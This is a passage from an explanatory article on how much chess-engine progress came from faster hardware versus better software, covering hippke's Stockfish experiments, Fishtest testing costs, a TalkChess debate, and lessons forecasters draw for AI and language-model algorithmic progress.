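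At the speed of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a common desktop processor in 1997, Stockfish 8 was still rated about 3,000. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, slightly below the 70 million of Intel's 100-megahertz 486, from 1994. By this estimate, an ordinary desktop computer with Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him using 480 special chess chips.

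hippke calls this situation a "hardware overhang", meaning that computers are already fast enough for a task but the algorithms aren't yet good enough. The chess programs people actually had on their desktops didn't reach Kasparov's rating until about 2006. hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation.

Twelve years of progress is a factor of 256 in computation if speed doubles every 18 months and 64 if it doubles every two years. The textbook's rates for a single processor give a factor of about 80 for 1994 to 2006, so the lower end of hippke's range looks more realistic.

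The overhang was smaller on the still slower 386 computers of the 1980s. According to hippke, this is because a very slow computer can't do much with any algorithm. This supports Christiano's third factor, since part of Stockfish's advantage disappears when computation is scarce. Later improvements may depend on speed even more. Stockfish's developers put version 11 at 150 points above version 8, but hippke suspected that returns were already diminishing on a machine as slow as a 486.

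In the 2021 follow-up, hippke used benchmarks of Stockfish 8 on old processors instead of the processors' instruction rates. The ratings below are for 22.5 seconds per move, the average under CCRL's time limit, and are interpolated from hippke's results.

| Processor | Year | Nodes per second | Nodes per move | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386DX, 33 MHz | 1989 | 1,000 | 22,500 | 2,550 |
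| Pentium, 75 MHz | 1995 | 6,200 | 140,000 | 2,980 |
| Pentium III, 500 MHz | 1999 | 127,000 | 2.9 million | 3,250 |

hippke's text says that Stockfish reached Kasparov's level in 1997. These figures put it between the 1989 and 1995 machines, which fits the original date of 1994 better.

A more serious weakness is that the method compares CCRL ratings with Kasparov's rating against humans. If CCRL's scale were 100 points too high, Stockfish would need about 1.5 times as much computation to match him, and the date would move by less than a year. An error of 200 points would move it by three or four years. The overhang would be substantial in either case.

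### Memory and endgame tables

A reader of the 2020 experiment objected that memory has improved less than processors. One core of a recent Intel chip executes about 600 times as many instructions per second as the 486, but the chip can read from memory only about 300 times as fast. It also waits around 100 clock cycles for data, while the 486 waited 15. The reader therefore expected Stockfish to do better on the old machine than hippke had estimated.

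hippke answered with benchmarks that point the other way. An AMD Ryzen examined 47 nodes for every million instructions it could execute, while a 150-megahertz Pentium examined only 20. (The reply attaches each figure to the wrong processor, but its conclusion is correct.) Stockfish therefore runs less efficiently on the older chip, perhaps partly because its code suits 64-bit processors. hippke treated the difference as a factor of two, equivalent to 18 months of hardware progress, which shortens the overhang slightly.

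The experiment also gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, while a typical 486 had at most tens of megabytes. hippke replied that extra memory helps only a little and probably accounts for less than a year of the overhang.

Endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, raise a similar problem. The full set for seven pieces takes 140 terabytes, far more than any disk of the 1990s could hold. hippke estimated that the full set adds about 50 rating points, or a year of progress at SSDF's average rate.

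Together, these corrections might shorten the overhang by about three years. But hippke ran Stockfish almost unchanged, and guessed that adapting it to an old machine might make it a few times faster. That speedup could cancel most of the corrections.

Engines with neural networks are harder to run on old computers. Leela needed roughly twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play at about 3,000 points. hippke warned that the oldest machines might not be able to run a large network, and one of Christiano's readers said that even NNUE, Stockfish's much smaller network, needs more memory than a 1997 computer had.

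### The computation behind the software

These experiments show that a 1994 computer could have run a much better program, but not that anyone could have written it then. Christiano wanted to leave out endgame tables, opening libraries and learned rules if producing them took more computation than programmers had available at the time. He warned that the results could otherwise greatly exaggerate what human research had achieved.

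Testing changes to Stockfish takes a lot of computing. Its testing system, Fishtest, started in early 2013, and by July 2024 the Chessprogramming wiki listed 2,226 people who had contributed computers to it and 363 developers. Those computers have now played about 10 billion games, using more than 20,000 years of processor time, or about a minute per game.

In hippke's benchmarks, one core of a 2021 AMD processor is roughly 700 times as fast as the 75-megahertz Pentium. At that ratio, a single Pentium would have needed about 15 million years to play the same games. That figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because many volunteers own slower machines, but no chess team of the 1990s could have played anywhere near that many games.

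Confirming even a single change could have taken centuries on the Pentium. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1638* (2026) describes a change to the way Stockfish uses stored search results. The change took 434,784 games to pass its first test, and its wins and losses imply a gain of about 0.7 points. At a minute per game, those games would take ten months on one modern core or about 600 years on the Pentium. Fishtest's short games take less time than average, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

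A programmer in 1995 could have tested changes with much smaller searches, but a change that helps a small search may not help a large one.

Neural networks need computation for training as well as testing. Stockfish's developers say version 18's new training system lets them use more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. The Pentium would need six months just to examine that many positions once with Stockfish 8's evaluation, and Leela's evaluations take far more computation.

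Go provides an extreme example. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that the program KataGo is rated about 2,300 on an online server when it runs on a single processor core and does only one trial search per move. Older Go programs couldn't reach that level even on large computer clusters. By the usual measure, this is an enormous software gain, but the reader credited it mainly to hardware that had made neural networks practical.

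Many other advances did not need such resources. For example, null-move pruning and alpha-beta search are decades older than Fishtest. Faster computers probably mattered most for tuning an engine, training its networks and finding very small gains.

### The 2025 debate on TalkChess

In October 2025, mclane proposed a much stricter test on the TalkChess forum. A modern program would have to beat the chess computers that Ed Schröder had programmed in the early 1990s while running on the same kind of hardware, with 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. If the program didn't fit, mclane suggested, the improvement might have come from hardware rather than software.

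A member called syzygy replied that the same argument would rule out all software progress since 1948, because the programmers of the 1980s had far better machines than Alan Turing did. He pointed to a match another member had posted between Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from June 2005, and a version of Stockfish from April 2020. Both ran on the same computer, and Stockfish used one core and no neural network. Fruit had 1,000 times as much time per game but lost heavily.

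Doubling every 18 months would give almost exactly that 1,000-fold difference over those 15 years. But a single core had become less than ten times faster by syzygy's estimate, and about eight times faster by the textbook's rates. Fruit's handicap was therefore more than 100 times the actual gain in single-core speed.

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer who posts as chrisw, thought most of the progress was "hardware enabled". He argued that more memory and much higher speeds had made possible new methods that earlier machines couldn't run. He wanted to limit Stockfish to 64 kilobytes for its tables. In reply, syzygy said that his own computer had two gigabytes in 2005, and that 512 megabytes would be more than enough for Stockfish. For the period since 2005, syzygy has the better argument, because the memory limits that Whittington and mclane had in mind date from much earlier.

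The two sides agreed more than their tone suggests. syzygy accepted that hardware had helped programmers improve their engines, through the internet and by letting them play many fast test games. The match between Stockfish and Fruit did not involve neural networks, but Stockfish had still benefited from seven years of testing on Fishtest. The match therefore shows that a 2005 computer could have run a far better program, but it is little evidence of how soon programmers could have written one without faster machines.

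Whittington gave an example that is hard to classify as either hardware or software progress, in which computers with more memory let someone extend endgame tables from ten pieces to eleven using the same method. In a match on equal machines, the gain would count as software progress, because the new program would come with the larger table.

### Does more testing make Stockfish improve faster?

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used Stockfish to study how research effort turns into better software. They defined the engine's efficiency by how little computation it needs to play at a given level, and treated every 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that Fishtest completed per day.

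They then fitted an equation that economists use for technological progress:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ.

Here *A* is the efficiency already achieved, *I* is the number of tests per day and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, estimated at 0.39, measures how much extra testing helps, and β, estimated at 0.48, measures how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves. Doubling the number of tests per day would raise the growth rate by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency would lower it by about 28%. If developers kept running the same number of tests per day, progress would gradually slow.

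Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, which is a doubling every 19 months if the growth compounds annually. That is almost the same as the software doubling time hippke found for Stockfish 3 and 13. Stockfish's developers later said that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. Those releases were about three years apart, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months, or faster.

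The 19-month figure depends on how many rating points a doubling of computing power is worth. If it were worth 50 points instead of 99, the same rise in ratings would mean that efficiency doubled every nine or ten months. Erdil and colleagues' value of 99 points is reasonable for Stockfish playing itself in very fast games, but too high for slow ones.

The number of tests, used here as the measure of research effort, grew by 23% a year, while efficiency grew by 55%. Dividing the two rates suggests that efficiency grows 2.4 times as fast as research effort, but Erdil and colleagues warn that this simple method is misleading here. Their fitted equation gives a long-run ratio of only 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. By that estimate, if tests kept growing at 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually fall to about 19% a year.

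This is some of the most direct evidence that software progress in chess depends on computation, but it isn't strong. Adding the number of tests to the equation made the later data that Erdil and colleagues had held back about 16 times as likely, yet they call the advantage slight. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas, so the ideas could be causing both the testing and the progress. The number of tests also depends on how many people propose changes, as well as on how many computers volunteers provide.

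### What AI forecasters took from chess

Grace collected her data on chess and five other fields to learn how algorithms might improve after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Christiano similarly wanted to know how much better software would become if AI systems could do AI research, since the effort going into software might then grow very quickly. Gains that came from adapting programs to faster chips would be a poor guide to how much software would improve in that case.

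In late 2021, Christiano described the results of a comparison that hippke had made for him between Fritz, the computer world champion of 1995, and Stockfish 8. He was writing on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay criticising forecasts of AGI based on biology. Christiano had chosen Stockfish 8, which has no neural network, so that the computation used in development would affect the result as little as possible.

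With Stockfish's algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about one fiftieth of the winner's computation. That is 5.6 doublings of software efficiency in 21 years, or one every 3.7 years. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered more at the 1995 level. But Christiano added that software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level, because the old algorithms basically couldn't reach it with any practical amount of computation.

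He thought the result was useful for judging how big a lead better software could give. A chess team that came back in time with 20 years of progress could have spent one-fiftieth as much on computation as its strongest rival. He noted that the advantage over Deep Blue would have been much larger.

Another participant responded with a deliberately simple model in which the rating is ln(ln(computation)) + *t*, where *t* is time and computation grows as *e*^*t*. The rating then rises at a rate of 1/*t* + 1, where 1/*t* comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware contributes more before *t* = 1, and software more afterwards. This roughly matches the history of chess, in which hardware's share fell over time. But the model gives software the same value at every speed, so it leaves out Christiano's third factor.

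The participants also disagreed about how well new programs run on old machines. One said they run poorly, and took this as support for Christiano's view that much software work consists of adapting to new hardware. Another replied that Stockfish beats historical engines given the same resources, except on machines so old that it doesn't fit in memory. hippke's experiments support this reply for the 1990s, but they also show that the advantage shrinks on slower machines.

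Some readers doubted that forecasters could learn much about AI from chess. One objected that people study chess because its progress has been unusually steady and easy to measure, so it reveals little about fields where a single breakthrough can change everything. Christiano answered that machine learning also advances through "a slow accumulation of little tricks". He didn't expect chess to settle the question, but thought forecasters who studied several fields would do better than those who studied none.

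### Comparison with language models

Software for training language models appears to improve much faster than chess software. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed estimates of how quickly the computation needed to reach a given capability falls. The review's author guesses that it falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. A tenfold annual gain is a doubling about every three and a half months, compared with 19 months for Stockfish. The two rates measure different things, though, because the language-model figures are for the computation used to train a model and the chess figures are for the computation an engine uses to choose a move.

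Some of the gains in language models also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. But the gain from a better training procedure stayed about the same at every scale. In its review, Epoch AI warns that the experiments were small, and that applying their results to the largest models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. It also suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better training data.

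The transformer result resembles the invented chess example, in which the new program's advantage grew with the speed of the computer. In both fields, a single figure for software progress can therefore mislead unless it comes with the scale at which it was measured. Forecasters who expect AI to improve its own software need to know how much of the past gain would have occurred without more computation.

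In the standard model described in Epoch AI's review, software could keep improving at an accelerating rate if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. The Stockfish estimate of 0.825 is below that threshold of 1, but its margin of error includes 1. The estimate also counts tests as the research effort. AI systems that replaced programmers wouldn't automatically supply the computers to run more tests, so they might speed up progress less than the estimate implies.

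Estimates of progress are much less certain for language models than for chess programs. The goal of chess never changes, so a program from 1995 can play one from 2026 and the result is meaningful. Tests of language models become too easy within a few years, and developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it equally useful for real work.

Testing also takes far less computation in chess, where developers can easily repeat a promising test in longer games. A new training method for a language model may work in a small experiment but fail in a large one, which can take a great deal of computation. Shortages of computation may therefore hold back software progress more in language models than they have in chess.
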